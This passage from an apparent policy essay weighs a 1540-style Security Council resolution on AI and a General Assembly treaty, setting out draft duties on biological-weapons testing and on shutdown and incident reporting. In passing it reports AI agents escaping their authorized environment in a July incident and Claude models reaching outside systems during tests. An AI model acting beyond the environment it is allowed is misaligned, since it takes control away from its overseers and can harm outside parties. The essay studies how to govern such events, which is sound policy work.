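Drafters can reduce these harms by acting early to define the danger narrowly, protect legitimate research and put human rights in the binding paragraphs. Promising to fix such problems later is not enough, because the Council took more than twenty years after resolution 1373 to adopt a general exemption from its asset freezes for humanitarian aid.

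Developing countries have another objection. The Stimson Center warns that standards written mainly in the global North may not reflect the needs or values of the South. A strict limit on releasing weights, for example, would protect people everywhere from some dangers, but it would take free models away from countries that cannot afford paid ones. Supporters can fairly answer that poor countries have the weakest defences against an epidemic. They would be more convincing if they also offered cheap access to safe models.

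### Drafting a 1540-style resolution on AI

A resolution modelled on 1540 might have eight parts:

1. a finding under Article 39 that certain uses of AI threaten the peace;
2. a definition of "covered models" by computing power, which a technical body could update;
3. a duty on biological weapons;
4. a duty on loss of control during development;
5. protection for research and human rights;
6. reports to the existing 1540 Committee;
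7. help for states that need it;
8. an expiry date after five years unless the Council renews it.

The duty on biological weapons could read:

> *Decides* that all States shall require anyone who releases a covered model, or sells access to one, to test beforehand whether it could substantially help non-State actors make or use biological weapons, and to withhold it until adequate safeguards are in place;

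This fits the earlier model fairly well, because it concerns non-state actors, no government openly defends the conduct, and the Council has already banned the weapons work itself. Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that resolution 1540 does not account for AI, which is intangible and has both peaceful and harmful uses. That is largely right, although the resolution does cover anyone who knowingly assists a weapons plot, whatever tool they use. It also covers "technology" on national control lists, so a government could probably bring dangerous model weights under its existing export controls. The new duty would extend obligations to developers who have no wish to help anyone make a weapon.

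Universal coverage would be useful because a person can host or modify an open-weight model in almost any country. But the duty has to take effect before release. Once people have copied the weights, they can often remove the safeguards, and no government can recall every copy. The words "substantially help" are also difficult to apply, since an explanation that helps a terrorist grow a virus may also help a vaccine researcher. Without an agreed test, 193 governments could interpret the words very differently.

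The duty on loss of control could read:

> *Decides* that all States shall require anyone who trains or internally runs a covered model in their territory to maintain a tested means of shutting it down, to suspend it if it acts outside its authorized environment, and to report the event to a national authority within 72 hours of discovering it;

In the July incident, this duty would have required the United States to have a law making OpenAI suspend the agents and report the escape within three days of discovering it. It would also have covered Anthropic, which Stanciuc notes has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. The duty would have given a government the chance to warn the victims, though it would not have prevented any of these events.

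The proposed resolution is more precise than much of resolution 1540, but it fits the 1540 model badly. Resolution 1540 aimed to reach states that lacked laws, whereas the leading AI developers are in a few powerful states with plenty of lawyers and engineers. If those states do not regulate their developers strictly, it is mostly by choice, and the two most important ones can veto the proposed resolution.

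| | Biological weapons duty | Loss-of-control duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | Developers and hosting services, potentially in many countries | A few developers, mostly in the United States and China |
| Risk of a veto | Moderate | Very high |
| What outsiders can check | Laws, and the answers of models on sale | Laws, but very little of what happens inside a company |
| Value of binding every state | High for hosting services; limited after weights are public | Low now; higher if developers start to move |
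| Hardest term to define | "Substantially help" | "Authorized environment" |

American and Chinese laws on their own developers would achieve most of what a universal loss-of-control duty could, without any UN vote. The best argument for making the duty universal is that strict rules in one country might drive developers to another, as shipowners register vessels where the rules are lax. This is a reasonable worry for the future, but a developer that moved would still need many chips and a lot of electricity, and the US government could block the export of those chips.

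The biological duty would be worth proposing separately, because combining the two would give the United States a reason to veto both. Even on its own, it would go to a committee that has no chair and too few experts, so its supporters would need to arrange for national AI institutes to do the testing.

### A treaty negotiated by all states

Governments could negotiate an AI treaty in the General Assembly instead of starting with a club. There is interest in AI at the Assembly, where 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 debate mentioned it, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A treaty negotiated there would also answer China's complaint about cliques and developing countries' fear of being handed rules that others wrote.

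A treaty is also harder to block than a Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. No single state can stop others from signing a treaty unless the negotiators decide everything by consensus. The countries that joined could agree to buy only AI products that pass common tests, which would put pressure on American companies even if the United States stayed out. Negotiators would also have time to write definitions and safeguards, as they did for the 1999 convention on terrorist financing.

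The obvious objection is that a treaty would take too long. That convention was relatively quick, yet it took about three and a half years from France's proposal to its entry into force, and AI models could change beyond recognition in that time. To keep up, a treaty could set the main duties and let a smaller expert body update the technical standards, though governments would then argue about who sits on that body.

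The more serious objection is that the most important countries might not join. The United States walked out of the UN tax talks and would probably do the same here. The remaining countries could regulate what they buy, but they could not control research inside American laboratories. If they weakened the text to win American consent, it might be no stronger than the Assembly's existing resolution on AI.

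The UN does not yet have a place to negotiate AI rules, since the Global Dialogue cannot adopt them. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set those safeguards. The General Assembly could create a negotiating committee by majority vote, as it did for tax. It would do better to start with biological weapons and incident reporting than with all of frontier AI, since China, the companies and many smaller states have at least some interest in both.
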